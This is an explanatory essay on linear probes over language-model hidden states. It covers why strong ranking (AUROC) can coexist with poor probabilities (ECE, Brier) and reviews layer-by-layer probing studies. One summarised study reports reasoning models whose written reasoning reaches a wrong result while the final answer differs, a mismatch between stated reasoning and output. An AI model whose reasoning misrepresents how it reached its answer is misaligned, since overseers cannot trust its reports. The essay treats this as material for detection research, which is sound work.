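# Separability and calibration in model internals: why a layer that decodes a label well may give poor probabilities

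## Ranking cases and giving probabilities: the two things a linear probe does

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal numbers of a neural network to find out whether those numbers contain a particular piece of information, such as whether the sentence the network has just read is true or whether a program has a security flaw. The network itself stays fixed during this training. For each case, the probe outputs a number between 0 and 1, which people use in two ways. Sometimes they only rank the cases from most to least likely to be positive. At other times they treat the number as a probability and expect about 80% of the cases with an output of 0.8 to be positive. A probe can rank cases almost perfectly and still give probabilities that are far off, and the size of the error can differ between layers of the same network.

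The distinction is older than probes, and meteorologists worked out most of its mathematics. Sanders (1963) divided a weather forecaster's work into sorting occasions into ordered categories of likelihood and labelling each category with a probability, both of which a probe does in one formula.

### From a hidden state to a probability

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. A language model first splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a list of numbers. Each layer then updates these lists, partly with information from other tokens. A token's list after a given layer is its hidden state, or activation, at that layer. In a mid-sized model, each list contains a few thousand numbers.

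*Calibration Across Layers* (Joshi, Ahmad and Modi, 2025) describes the layers of a language model as a stack of blocks that all update one shared "residual stream". At the end, a matrix turns the final hidden state into a score for every possible next token. The model doesn't normally apply this matrix to earlier hidden states, so a researcher who wants to extract information from one has to add a separate tool, the simplest of which is a linear probe.

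Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed linear probes for networks that classify images. They fitted a separate linear classifier to the features of each layer and kept the classifiers from influencing the network, so that the probes measured each layer without changing it. Work on language models follows the same pattern. *LPASS* (2025) describes a classifier after each layer that predicts a simple property from the hidden states, such as the number of lines in a piece of code.

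For a yes-or-no label the usual probe is logistic regression. Write h for the hidden state, a vector of d numbers. The probe has d weights w and one further number b, and it computes

score: s = w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

probability: p = sigmoid(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The score, or logit, can be any number. The sigmoid maps it to a number between 0 and 1. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, a score of 2 becomes 0.88, and a score of −4 becomes 0.02. To train the probe, a researcher collects hidden states with known labels and runs an algorithm that searches for the w and b that minimise the log loss, a penalty on wrong probabilities. As Alain and Bengio note, this problem is convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best.

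A linear probe can use only what a weighted sum can extract. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a picture of a lion and the raw bytes of the image file. The bytes contain at least as much information as the picture, but a person in the savannah can act only on the picture. Similarly, a layer may contain a fact in a form that no linear probe can read. A probe measures linear separability, which is how well a weighted sum can tell positive cases from negative ones.

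Alain and Bengio reported classification error instead of log loss for many of their experiments, reasoning that error is often what matters in the end. Classification error depends only on which class gets the largest output, so for a yes-or-no probe, giving a class a probability of 0.51 counts the same as giving it 0.99. These results therefore don't measure how good the probabilities are.

### Measuring the ranking

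The standard measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve comes from sliding a threshold along the scores and plotting, at each position, the share of positives above the threshold against the share of negatives above it. The area has a simpler reading. Take every pair that consists of one positive and one negative case, and count how often the positive case has the higher score, with a tie as half a success:

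AUROC = (pairs with s_pos > s_neg + ½ × tied pairs) / (number of positives × number of negatives)

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The formula uses the scores only to compare them with one another. LMU Munich's *Introduction to Machine Learning* therefore calls AUROC a rank-based metric and connects it with the Mann–Whitney U statistic, which comes from a much older test of whether one group tends to have higher values than another.

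Strictly increasing transformations of the scores therefore cannot change AUROC. If g is such a function, then g(s₁) > g(s₂) exactly when s₁ > s₂, so every pair keeps its order. The sigmoid is strictly increasing, so in exact arithmetic a probe's AUROC is the same whether one computes it from scores or from probabilities. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, the sigmoid of any score above roughly 17 rounds to 1, which creates ties, so the raw scores are the safer input. Multiplying all scores by ten, adding three to them or cubing them also leaves AUROC unchanged, although each operation changes the probabilities a great deal.

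### Measuring the probabilities

A probe is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p that it outputs, a fraction p of the cases with that output are positive. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) defines the error at level p as the difference between p and the true fraction. If the output is 0.9 and only 80% of those cases are positive, the error is 0.1 and the classifier is overconfident at that level. If 95% are positive, it is underconfident. Below 0.5 the directions reverse, so an output of 0.1 is overconfident if 20% of the cases are positive. To show how large such errors can be in whole networks, the paper cites an image classifier with an average top probability of 87% and an accuracy of 72%.

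A reliability diagram shows calibration errors. To make one, an analyst sorts the cases into bins by the probe's output, often ten bins of width 0.1, and plots each bin's mean output on the horizontal axis and its observed share of positives on the vertical axis. If the probe is perfectly calibrated, all points lie on the diagonal. An overconfident probe gives a curve flatter than the diagonal, above it on the left and below it on the right, and an underconfident probe gives a steeper one. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) note in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the diagram does not show how many cases each bin holds, so a large departure from the diagonal may involve only a few cases.

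Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number and does take the bin sizes into account. In 2015 Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*, defined it for binary labels as

ECE = Σ_k (n_k / n) × |o_k − e_k|

where n_k is the number of cases in bin k, n the number of all cases, o_k the share of positives in the bin and e_k the mean output in the bin. The result depends on the choice of bins, and with few cases it also carries a sampling error that can be as large as the differences of interest.

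For networks with many classes, Guo and colleagues use a variant of ECE that compares the probability of the top class, called the confidence, with the accuracy. Applied to a binary probe, this variant can miss an error completely. Suppose a probe outputs 0.3 for half of the cases, of which 20% are positive, and 0.7 for the other half, of which 60% are positive. Every output is 0.1 too high, and the binary formula gives an ECE of 0.1. But the probe's confidence is 70% in every case, while its accuracy is 80% in the first half and 60% in the second. All cases therefore share a bin, where the average accuracy is also 70%, and the variant gives an ECE of 0. The binary formula is the right one for a probe with a yes-or-no label, but a paper that reports "ECE" may mean either.

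Two further measures need no bins. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between output and outcome, with the outcome y equal to 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added up the squared differences for both classes, rain and no rain, so his version runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern one. The log loss, also known as negative log likelihood or cross-entropy, is

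log loss = −(1/n) Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

Both are proper scores, meaning that stating the true probability gives the best average score. A probe with a good log loss can still be poorly calibrated, because a proper score combines how well the probe separates cases with how well its probabilities match observed frequencies, and a gain in one can hide a loss in the other. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) argues that proper scores do not measure calibration directly, and notes that networks trained on a proper score are often uncalibrated.

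### Four groups of a hundred cases

A small example shows how much the measures can differ. Suppose a probe divides 400 cases into four groups of 100 by their score. From the lowest-scoring group to the highest, the groups contain 10, 40, 60 and 90 positive cases. With 200 positives and 200 negatives, there are 40,000 positive-negative pairs. The positive case is in the higher group in 29,700 of them, and the two cases share a group in 6,600. Ties count as half, so AUROC is (29,700 + 3,300) / 40,000 = 0.825.

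Everything so far holds for any probabilities that rise from each of the four groups to the next. The table compares three such sets of probabilities and also includes a probe that gives every case the base rate, the share of positives in the whole dataset.

| Outputs for the four groups | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 / 0.4 / 0.6 / 0.9 (calibrated) | 0.825 | 0 | 0.165 | 0.499 |
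| 0.01 / 0.2 / 0.8 / 0.99 (overconfident) | 0.825 | 0.145 | 0.189 | 0.624 |
| 0.4 / 0.48 / 0.52 / 0.6 (underconfident) | 0.825 | 0.19 | 0.213 | 0.619 |
| 0.5 for every case | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.693 |

The overconfident outputs differ from the true rates by 0.09, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.09, an average of 0.145. The underconfident outputs differ by 0.3, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.3. All three probes have the same AUROC, so AUROC alone cannot distinguish them.

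Other increasing maps would raise the ECE further. As all four outputs move towards 0 while keeping their order, the ECE approaches 0.5, the base rate. Any value between 0 and that limit is possible. The range is wider when positives are rare. For example, if 1% of cases are positive and a probe outputs 0.99 for every positive and 0.98 for every negative, the AUROC is 1 but the ECE is 0.97.

The constant probe, conversely, has an ECE of 0 because half of the cases with an output of 0.5 are positive, but it cannot distinguish one case from another. A low ECE alone therefore doesn't show that a probe is useful. Brier considered such a forecaster in an example where rain fell on 3 of 10 occasions. A forecaster with no skill does best to state 0.3 every time, which scores 0.42 on Brier's doubled scale, where lower is better. The actual forecasts scored 0.19.

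The overconfident probe has a better ECE and Brier score than the underconfident one but a worse log loss, because log loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Moving the extreme outputs from 0.01 and 0.99 to 0.001 and 0.999 barely changes the Brier score, which rises from 0.189 to 0.190. The log loss rises to 0.735, which is worse than always predicting 0.5, even though the ranking is unchanged. Comparisons of layers by log loss therefore partly reflect how the probes behave on a few very confident errors.

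### What recalibration can repair

Sanders found that the Brier score is the sum of a measure of the sorting and a measure of the labelling. Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, then gave a version with three terms, which has become the standard:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Suppose the probe has K distinct output values. Let P_k be the k-th value, n_k the number of cases that receive it, o_k the share of positives among them, and ō the base rate. In the notation of Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, with o_k written for the share instead of the count, the terms are

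reliability = Σ_k (n_k / n) (o_k − P_k)²

resolution = Σ_k (n_k / n) (o_k − ō)²

uncertainty = ō (1 − ō)

Despite its name, reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better and a calibrated probe has a reliability of 0. It resembles ECE, but with squares in place of absolute values. Resolution measures how far the groups differ from the base rate. Higher resolution is better because it lowers the Brier score. Uncertainty depends only on the data, so no probe can affect it.

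In the four-group example, uncertainty is 0.25 and resolution is 0.085 for all three rising sets of outputs. Their Brier scores differ only because of reliability, which is 0 for the calibrated outputs, 0.024 for the overconfident ones and 0.048 for the underconfident ones. The constant probe has a reliability of 0 and a resolution of 0, so its Brier score equals the uncertainty, 0.25.

Recalibration replaces each of the probe's outputs with a better one and leaves its weights unchanged. In the simplest form, every case with output P_k gets the observed share o_k instead. Siegert shows that this replacement lowers the Brier score by exactly the reliability term, and that resolution is the advantage of the recalibrated outputs over a constant forecast of the base rate. Zhu and Ebert state more generally that statistical correction can in principle always restore reliability but cannot improve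 resolution.

Suppose a fifth probe cannot tell the lowest group from the second or the third from the highest. It outputs 0.25 for the lower 200 cases and 0.75 for the upper 200, and both probabilities are correct. Its ECE is 0, its AUROC is 0.75 and its Brier score is 0.1875. The overconfident probe has nearly the same Brier score, 0.189, but recalibration lowers that to 0.165 and does not improve the fifth probe's score. If these were probes at two layers of a network, the overconfident one would probably be the better choice for anyone with some labels to spare for recalibration.

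*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) derives a decomposition for proper scores in general, so log loss splits in the same way as squared error. Miscalibration accounts for 0.125 of the 0.624 log loss for the overconfident outputs, and 0.120 of the 0.619 for the underconfident ones.

Real probes have continuous outputs, so almost every case has its own value. Taken literally, the formulas then treat each case as a group of one, the "observed share" is simply the label, and recalibration appears to be perfect. The common remedy is to bin the outputs, but then the three terms no longer add up exactly to the Brier score. Siegert recommends recalibrating with an explicit method that does not overfit, such as logistic regression, and using the Brier score before recalibration minus the Brier score after it as the reliability term. The result depends on the method,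 but has the advantage of measuring the improvement that method delivers.

Resolution and AUROC usually rise and fall together, but resolution depends on how the outputs group the cases, while AUROC depends on their order. An experiment by Naeini and colleagues on simulated data shows the difference. They gave a linear classifier a problem that no straight line can solve, and its scores had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. Replacing each score with the share of positives in its bin raised the AUROC to 0.84. The original scores contained information about the label, but higher scores did not consistently correspond to a higher share of positives, and binning reordered them. Recalibration preserves the ranking only if the map from old to new outputs is increasing. Isotonic regression, which fits the best non-decreasing map, nearly meets this condition, but it may merge neighbouring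 scores into ties and so change the AUROC somewhat.

### Direction, slope, offset and shape

The formula of the probe can now be taken apart. Any weight vector w has a length, ‖w‖, and a direction, the vector u of length 1 that points the same way. So

p = sigmoid(‖w‖ × (u·h) + b)

The direction u determines how the probe combines the hidden state's numbers, and therefore how it orders the cases. It is the only part of the formula that affects AUROC. The length ‖w‖ sets how quickly the output moves from near 0 to near 1 as u·h increases. The offset b shifts all scores up or down together. The true share of positives may rise with u·h along a curve with a different shape from the sigmoid.

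The standard recalibration methods leave the direction unchanged and differ in which of the other parts they refit, using labelled cases held out from training. Guo and colleagues describe Platt scaling as fitting a new slope a and a new offset b in sigmoid(a × score + b). Temperature scaling refits only the slope. Isotonic regression does not use the sigmoid.

Errors of slope, shape and offset affect the outputs differently, as the four groups show. The underconfident outputs, 0.4 / 0.48 / 0.52 / 0.6, have almost entirely a slope error. Multiplying their scores by 5.4 changes the outputs to 0.10 / 0.39 / 0.61 / 0.90, with an ECE below 0.005. For the overconfident outputs, the multiplier that minimises log loss is about 0.44, which gives 0.11 / 0.35 / 0.65 / 0.89. This lowers the ECE from 0.145 to 0.03 but leaves some error, because no single multiplier corrects both the inner and the outer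 groups. The remaining error is one of shape, which isotonic regression would remove. Adding 1 to every score of the calibrated probe produces an offset error. The outputs become 0.23 / 0.64 / 0.80 / 0.96, all too high, and the ECE is 0.16.

Poor calibration can come entirely from the shape of the relation between scores and probabilities. In a second simulation, Naeini and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a classifier whose raw scores are not probabilities, with a curved boundary that suited the data. Its AUROC was 1.00 and its ECE 0.14. Platt scaling left the ECE at 0.15, while isotonic regression brought it to 0.00, and the AUROC stayed at 1.00 under both. Near-perfect ranking and a two-number correction like Platt scaling therefore do not guarantee good probabilities, although one artificial data set in a paper promoting a rival method does not show that Platt scaling fails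 in general.

The parts are also less independent than the formula suggests, because the right slope depends on the direction. Bai and colleagues work this out for an idealised case in which the inputs follow a standard normal distribution and the labels follow a logistic model with true weights w*. If a classifier learns weights ŵ at an angle θ to the true ones, then among the cases with output p the true share of positives is

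E[ sigmoid( (‖w*‖ / ‖ŵ‖) × cos θ × logit(p) + sin θ × ‖w*‖ × Z ) ]

where logit(p) is the score that corresponds to p, Z is a standard normal variable and E is the average over Z. The ratio of the lengths is the slope error. The angle enters twice: cos θ shrinks the part of the true score that the classifier captures, and sin θ brings in the part it misses, which acts as noise and pulls the average towards 0.5.

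If a learned weight vector has the correct length, 2, but points 45 degrees away from the true direction, only about 76% of the cases with an output of 0.9 are positive. The classifier is overconfident even though its slope equals the true one, because a less accurate direction requires a gentler slope. Probes at two layers can therefore have weight vectors of the same length, on hidden states of the same size, and still differ in calibration because the direction available at one layer is worse.

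## What has been measured layer by layer

An experiment can test whether separability and calibration diverge across a network's layers by training the same kind of probe for the same label at every layer. It then has to report both how well each probe ranks examples and how good its probabilities are. Few studies seem to have published both measurements for every layer. Three from 2026 did, with different results. In one, the ranking is near perfect at most depths while the calibration varies. In the other two, the layers with the best ranking also have the best probabilities.

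### Near-perfect ranking with varying calibration

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found the clearest gap in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*. They studied how reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before their final answer, handle a mistake in that chain. They had GPT-5 write the first steps of a solution with an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, inserted these steps at the start of the model's reasoning and let the model continue. Often the reasoning never corrected the error and reached a wrong result, but the final answer was right. In one example about a woman who sells her ducks' eggs, the reasoning concludes that she earns $20 a day, but the final answer is the correct $18.

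Phan and colleagues trained linear probes to distinguish runs with correct reasoning from runs with an injected error and incorrect reasoning. They paired one run of each kind, from the same model, for each of 1,000 questions from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Both runs in a pair reached the correct answer. At each layer, they averaged the hidden states over all tokens of the final answer to get one vector per run, then trained a probe on these vectors for 100 epochs (passes through the training data). The probe has two outputs, one per class, and works like logistic regression on the difference between them. They trained probes for Qwen3-4B and for three DeepSeek-R1 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and tested them on GSM8K and on MATH500, a set of harder problems not used in training.

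In all four models, AUROC is close to 1 at most depths, and on GSM8K it is high almost from the first layer. ECE follows a different course. It tends to be high in the lower layers and improves considerably in the middle ones. On MATH500 it varies much more and has erratic spikes, although the probes' performance on the two datasets is similar at most layers. Phan and colleagues present these curves as a plot and describe them in words. They give values for the best layer of each model:

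| Model | Best layer | AUROC, GSM8K | ECE, GSM8K | AUROC, MATH500 | ECE, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 21 of 36 | 1.000 | 0.002 | 1.000 | 0.026 |
| R1-8B | 31 of 32 | 0.998 | 0.019 | 0.996 | 0.022 |
| R1-14B | 28 of 48 | 1.000 | 0.003 | 0.998 | 0.012 |
| R1-32B | 38 of 64 | 1.000 | 0.002 | 0.997 | 0.008 |

These layers were chosen for high AUROC and low ECE on GSM8K. AUROC barely varies across layers, so ECE probably decided most of the choices. In three of the models the chosen layer is 58–59% of the way through the network, but in R1-8B it is close to the output. The GSM8K values may be somewhat too favorable, because each is the best of several dozen layers, apparently on the same data used to choose the layer. The MATH500 values do not have this problem and are still low.

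### What a high ECE means when the ranking is near perfect

Phan and colleagues do not say whether the probabilities in the lower layers are too extreme or not extreme enough. The definitions of AUROC and ECE are nearly sufficient to infer which, but this inference is not a result of their paper.

Suppose the AUROC is exactly 1. Every positive case then scores higher than every negative one, so any given output occurs in only one of the classes, and the correct probability for it is either 0 or 1. An output on the correct side of 0.5 cannot be too extreme, only too close to 0.5. If each bin also contains cases of only one class, the ECE is the average distance between output and label. With equal numbers of positives and negatives,

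ECE = ½ × (1 − (m_pos − m_neg))

where m_pos is the mean output for the positives and m_neg the mean output for the negatives. If a probe outputs 0.7 for every positive and 0.3 for every negative, its accuracy is 100% and its ECE is 0.3. With outputs of 0.55 and 0.45, the ECE is 0.45. Both probes are underconfident, and a larger slope would repair them.

A misplaced threshold can produce an equally high ECE. Suppose all positives have a score of 4 and all negatives a score of −4. The outputs are 0.98 and 0.02, and the ECE is 0.02. Adding 4.5 to every score raises the outputs to nearly 1 and 0.62. The ranking is still perfect, but the ECE is now 0.31, and anyone who uses 0.5 as the threshold will classify every case as positive. The error comes from the offset, and a gentler slope would barely reduce it, even though an output of 0.62 for cases that are all negative counts as overconfident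 under the usual definition.

This happens with real data too. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) compares five classifiers on 61 test cases from a chronic kidney disease dataset. All five have an AUROC of 1.00, but the logistic regression has an accuracy of only 0.77. It classified every positive case correctly but only 39% of the negative ones. The paper suggests that a miscalibrated intercept, the offset b in the formula, may have pushed most outputs above the threshold.

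When the AUROC is slightly below 1, overconfidence can cause only a small calibration error. If a probe's only fault is too large a slope, its ECE cannot exceed its error rate at a threshold of 0.5. In the most extreme case, the probe always outputs 0 or 1, and its ECE equals that error rate. The error rate at a given AUROC depends on the distribution of the scores. If the two classes are equally large and their scores form bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.998 corresponds to an error rate of about 2%, and an AUROC of 0.95 to one of about 12%. Overconfidence alone could therefore explain the ECE of 0.019 at layer 31 of R1-8B, but not an ECE of 0.2 or 0.3 at a lower layer with an AUROC near 1. The poorly calibrated probes in the lower layers were most likely underconfident, had a misplaced threshold, or both.

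If the lower layers have small activations, that could explain the underconfidence. A probe would need large weights to produce large scores, and 100 epochs may be too few to learn them. The spikes on MATH500 look more like threshold errors. The probes learned their offsets on GSM8K, and a different kind of problem may shift the scores of both classes by an amount that varies by layer.

The version of ECE that Phan and colleagues used matters little here, because the version that compares confidence with accuracy gives the same result as the binary formula as long as the outputs fall on the correct side of 0.5.

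### An injected error is not a wrong answer

The label in this experiment is unusually easy to detect. Both runs of a pair end with a correct answer, so a probe that separates them detects whether the reasoning contained an injected error, not whether the answer is wrong. The probes succeed almost from the first layer, where the network has done little processing, which suggests that fairly simple features of the text may be enough.

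Phan and colleagues tested whether their probes detect only the style of corrupted reasoning by applying them to runs in which the model did not recover from the injected error and gave a wrong final answer. A probe that detects only corruption should put nearly all of these runs in the same class as the recovered ones. The probes put 64% to 68% of them there, depending on the model, compared with at least 98.6% of the recovered runs. Phan and colleagues consider the lower figure close to the 50% of a coin flip and conclude that the probes respond to recovery. But a probe that responded to recovery alone should have put few of the unrecovered runs in that class, so the injected error itself apparently contributes a good part of the signal.

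They also trained new probes to tell recovered runs from unrecovered ones. Both kinds contain an injected error, so the label depends on whether the final answer is right, which is closer to what most users want to know. The ranking is good but no longer near perfect. On GSM8K, AUROC ranges from 0.886 to 0.991 and ECE from 0.026 to 0.077.

The results on MATH500 differ between models. For R1-14B, the AUROC hardly changes, from 0.886 to 0.878, while the ECE rises from 0.073 to 0.253. R1-32B shows a similar rise in ECE, from 0.077 to 0.252, with a somewhat larger loss of AUROC. For R1-8B, the AUROC falls from 0.915 to 0.856, but the ECE improves slightly, from 0.068 to 0.058.

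In the bell-curve case, too large a slope alone could produce an ECE of at most about 0.2 at an AUROC of 0.88, so an offset error probably contributes to the miscalibration in the two larger models. This is plausible because Phan and colleagues gave both classes equal total weight in the loss, which sets the offset as if recovered and unrecovered runs were equally common.

The paper reports only one layer per model for this more useful label, so its evidence that calibration improves with depth while the ranking stays the same comes only from the easy label.

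### Where the two peaks coincide

In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) probed every layer for a harder label, whether a model's answer to a factual question is correct. They wanted better confidence estimates than the percentages that reasoning models write next to their answers. They sampled answers from Qwen3-14B (40 layers) and Ministral-3-8B (34 layers) and had another language model grade them. For each model, they trained logistic regression probes on the hidden state just before the answer, using about 10,000 answers to questions from TriviaQA, a quiz dataset.

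The search covered every layer, a range of regularisation strengths (penalties on large weights) and two vectors per layer. These vectors were the residual stream and the output of the layer's MLP, one of the blocks that update the stream. Xi and colleagues list 1,760 configurations for Qwen and 1,496 for Ministral. They trained each configuration with three random seeds and averaged the probabilities.

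In both models, probes do better than chance from the early layers on. Ranking and calibration are both best on a broad plateau, which the paper puts at roughly 60–65% of the depth. The layers it lists cover a slightly wider range, 53–68% in Qwen (layers 21–27) and 59–71% in Ministral (layers 20–24). Closer to the output, performance declines on datasets other than TriviaQA.

The probe selected for Qwen reads the residual stream at layer 24. On TriviaQA it has an AUROC of 0.948 and an ECE of 0.015. The values are similar on EntityQuestions, which was not in its training data, at 0.913 and 0.014. Both measures are worse on NQ-open, at 0.826 and 0.078, and on SimpleQA, at 0.704 and 0.075.

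The two peaks need not coincide mathematically, because a layer with little information about the label could still support a calibrated probe, such as one that always outputs the base rate. The test data may partly explain why they do. Xi and colleagues plot one curve per dataset, and three of the four datasets were new to the probes. In the probe training data for Qwen, 73.5% of the answers were correct, but the model answers only about 27% of the EntityQuestions and 7% of the SimpleQA questions correctly. A probe at an uninformative layer that outputs 0.735 for every case would have an ECE of about 0.47 on EntityQuestions and 0.67 on SimpleQA. When the base rate changes this much, a probe can give good probabilities only if it can also distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, so ranking and calibration will rise together to some extent. TriviaQA is a cleaner test because its base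 rate is nearly the same in training and testing.

Layers and settings on the plateau can also differ considerably in calibration on unfamiliar data. For each model, Xi and colleagues examined the 40 configurations whose Brier scores on held-out TriviaQA data were within 0.005 of the best, a practically negligible difference. Among the Qwen configurations, the worst ECE is 0.079 on EntityQuestions and 0.164 on NQ-open, compared with 0.014 and 0.078 for the selected probe. The configurations may differ in regularisation and choice of vector as well as layer, so depth may not explain the whole spread.

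They also had the Qwen probe at each layer pick the most promising of several answers to the same question. The accuracy of the picked answers varied little across the 40 layers, from 0.748 to 0.778 on TriviaQA and from 0.431 to 0.471 on NQ-open. This is because the probe's high AUROC mostly reflects how well it distinguishes questions the model can answer from questions it cannot. Among answers to the same question, the Qwen probe's AUROC is only 0.650. The plateau in AUROC therefore describes how well the probe separates questions far more than how well it separates answers to the same question, and a layer that is good at one need not be good at the other.

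### Why Brier maps resemble AUROC maps

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) probed different positions in the text as well as different layers. They used Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a 36-layer language model that predicts news events, and trained probes to tell whether its forecast would prove correct. At each layer they read the hidden states up to one of seven points, from the start of the reasoning to its end. They also compared three ways of pooling the hidden states of many tokens into one input for the probe. Mean pooling takes the plain average, and attention pooling takes an average with learned weights. Covariance pooling multiplies pairs of learned features and averages the products over the tokens, so the probe is not linear in the hidden states, although its last step is linear.

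In total, 756 probes were tested on 3,020 forecasts without recalibration. AUROC is highest in roughly layers 18 to 24, and the best probe uses covariance pooling at layer 21 at the end of the reasoning. Brier scores are low in much the same region where AUROC is high.

They mapped the Brier score rather than ECE because a probe near chance can have a trivially low ECE. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) describes probes for a rare failure it calls parametric temporal conflict. Their ECEs are below 0.02, which would look excellent in a layer-by-layer map, but their AUROCs are between 0.47 and 0.66.

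The Brier score avoids this problem but has another: it partly measures how well cases are ranked. When layers are tested on the same cases, their Brier scores differ only through the reliability and resolution terms, and resolution usually rises with AUROC. If resolution varies more than reliability, the map of the Brier score will resemble the map of AUROC regardless of calibration. The agreement that Sarfati and colleagues found is therefore partly a result of how the Brier score is defined.

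Xi and colleagues decomposed the Brier score of their selected Qwen probe into reliability and resolution. On TriviaQA, reliability is 0.001 and resolution is 0.116. On NQ-open, where the ECE is a noticeable 0.078, they are 0.009 and 0.077. Because reliability consists of squared errors, even an ECE of 0.1 can add as little as 0.01 to the Brier score. Reliability is larger than resolution only on SimpleQA (0.019 against 0.004), where few answers are correct and the probe hardly separates them from the incorrect ones.

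*Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) illustrates the same limitation with three hypothetical probes. The paper still uses the Brier score on validation data to set the regularisation strength for its own probes, which are trained at every layer. This is reasonable when the aim is a single number for overall quality.

The forecasting study itself gives evidence that a Brier map can miss calibration errors. Sarfati and colleagues report that probes with attention pooling rank well but are persistently overconfident, while probes with covariance pooling rank about as well and are far better calibrated. Yet they describe low Brier scores as matching high AUROCs for all the probes together. The type of pooling strongly affected calibration in this experiment, but the layer's effect remains uncertain from the Brier maps.

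Sarfati and colleagues also trained probes on two other models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, and reported ECE directly for some of the probes. For GLM-4.5-Air, they selected a probe with attention pooling at layer 18, which has an AUROC of 0.783 and an ECE of 0.102. A linear probe at layer 24 has the lowest ECE, 0.097. However, a difference of 0.005 on 2,960 test forecasts is weak evidence that layer 24 is better for calibration, and the two probes also differ in type.

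### Possible reasons for the different results

The difficulty of the label is probably one reason Phan and colleagues found a gap where the other two groups found agreement. If nearly every layer separates the classes almost perfectly, AUROC can barely vary, so any difference between layers has to appear in the probabilities. With a harder label, AUROC changes with depth, and layers that separate the classes poorly have poor Brier scores for that reason alone.

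The training recipes differ as well. Phan and colleagues used the same optimiser settings and number of epochs at every layer, even though settings that suit one layer may leave the scores at another too small or too large. Xi and colleagues tried many regularisation strengths at each layer. Sarfati and colleagues kept the version of each probe with the lowest log loss on validation data, and they credit this step with producing calibrated probabilities without further correction. Since log loss penalises bad probabilities, both procedures can remove much of the miscalibration before anyone measures it. On this reading, the high ECE in the lower layers comes partly from the training recipe. An experiment that trained probes for both kinds of label with both kinds of recipe could separate the two explanations, but none of the three studies ran one.

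### Sweeps with only one of the two measures

Most other layer sweeps mainly measure ranking. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) plots the AUROC of linear probes at every layer for three models and four datasets. For the best layer it also gives accuracy at a fixed threshold of 0.5, which is a crude check of the offset. On the synthetic dataset, nonlinear probes with an AUROC of at least 0.998 have an accuracy between 0.975 and 0.992, so 0.5 cannot be far from their best threshold. But accuracy would be the same if every output stayed on its side of 0.5 and lay between 0.45 and 0.55, so it cannot reveal underconfidence.

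*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) trained a logistic regression at every layer to detect errors and kept the layer with the highest cross-validated AUROC. It then set the decision threshold separately, using scores for cases outside each probe's training data. This corrects a misplaced threshold for yes-or-no decisions but does not turn the scores into probabilities.

Choosing a layer by AUROC becomes arbitrary when several layers reach the maximum. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) studies five language models after further training on incorrect responses. In four of them, the best layer is layer 1, 2 or 3, with an AUROC of 1.0. The paper includes reliability diagrams for the best layer of each model, which most such studies do not. But these early layers are in the part of the network where Phan and colleagues found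 the highest ECEs. A later layer with the same AUROC might have given better probabilities.

*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) reports both separability (AUROC above 0.7) and calibration (ECE below 0.1) for probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct, tested on data like the training data. It compares these values across models and datasets, but not across layers. Logit lens sweeps measure calibration across layers, but for the model's own next-token confidence, without a trained probe.

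*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest to a pure comparison of probabilities. It covers every layer of 12 models, with probes that classify statements as true, false or neither. At each layer the authors recalibrated the probe before computing its log loss, and they kept the layer with the lowest loss for each model and dataset. Their curves show how useful each layer is after correction, but not which layers needed the most correction. The authors used the same data to fit the correction and compute the loss, so they treat the sweep as a way to select a layer, not as an independent estimate of calibration.

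## Why a probe trained on few labels is overconfident

A hidden state has thousands of dimensions, but researchers often have only a few hundred or a few thousand labelled cases to train a probe on. A hyperplane, the flat boundary where the probe's score is 0, can then usually separate all the positive training cases from all the negative ones. When it can, logistic regression has no best set of weights, because the log loss keeps falling as the weights grow. Training therefore pushes the probe's outputs towards 0 and 1, even when the label is much less predictable than that. With enough labels, the best weights are finite, but logistic regression without a penalty on large weights stays overconfident even at sample sizes that few probing experiments reach.

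### Training data that a hyperplane can split

Logistic regression has a finite best set of weights if and only if the classes overlap in the training data. *On the existence of maximum likelihood estimates in logistic regression models* (Albert and Anderson, 1984) established this condition, and *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) summarises it. The data are completely separated if some choice of weights gives every positive case a score above 0 and every negative case a score below 0. They are quasi-completely separated if this works except for some cases that score exactly 0. Otherwise, the classes overlap.

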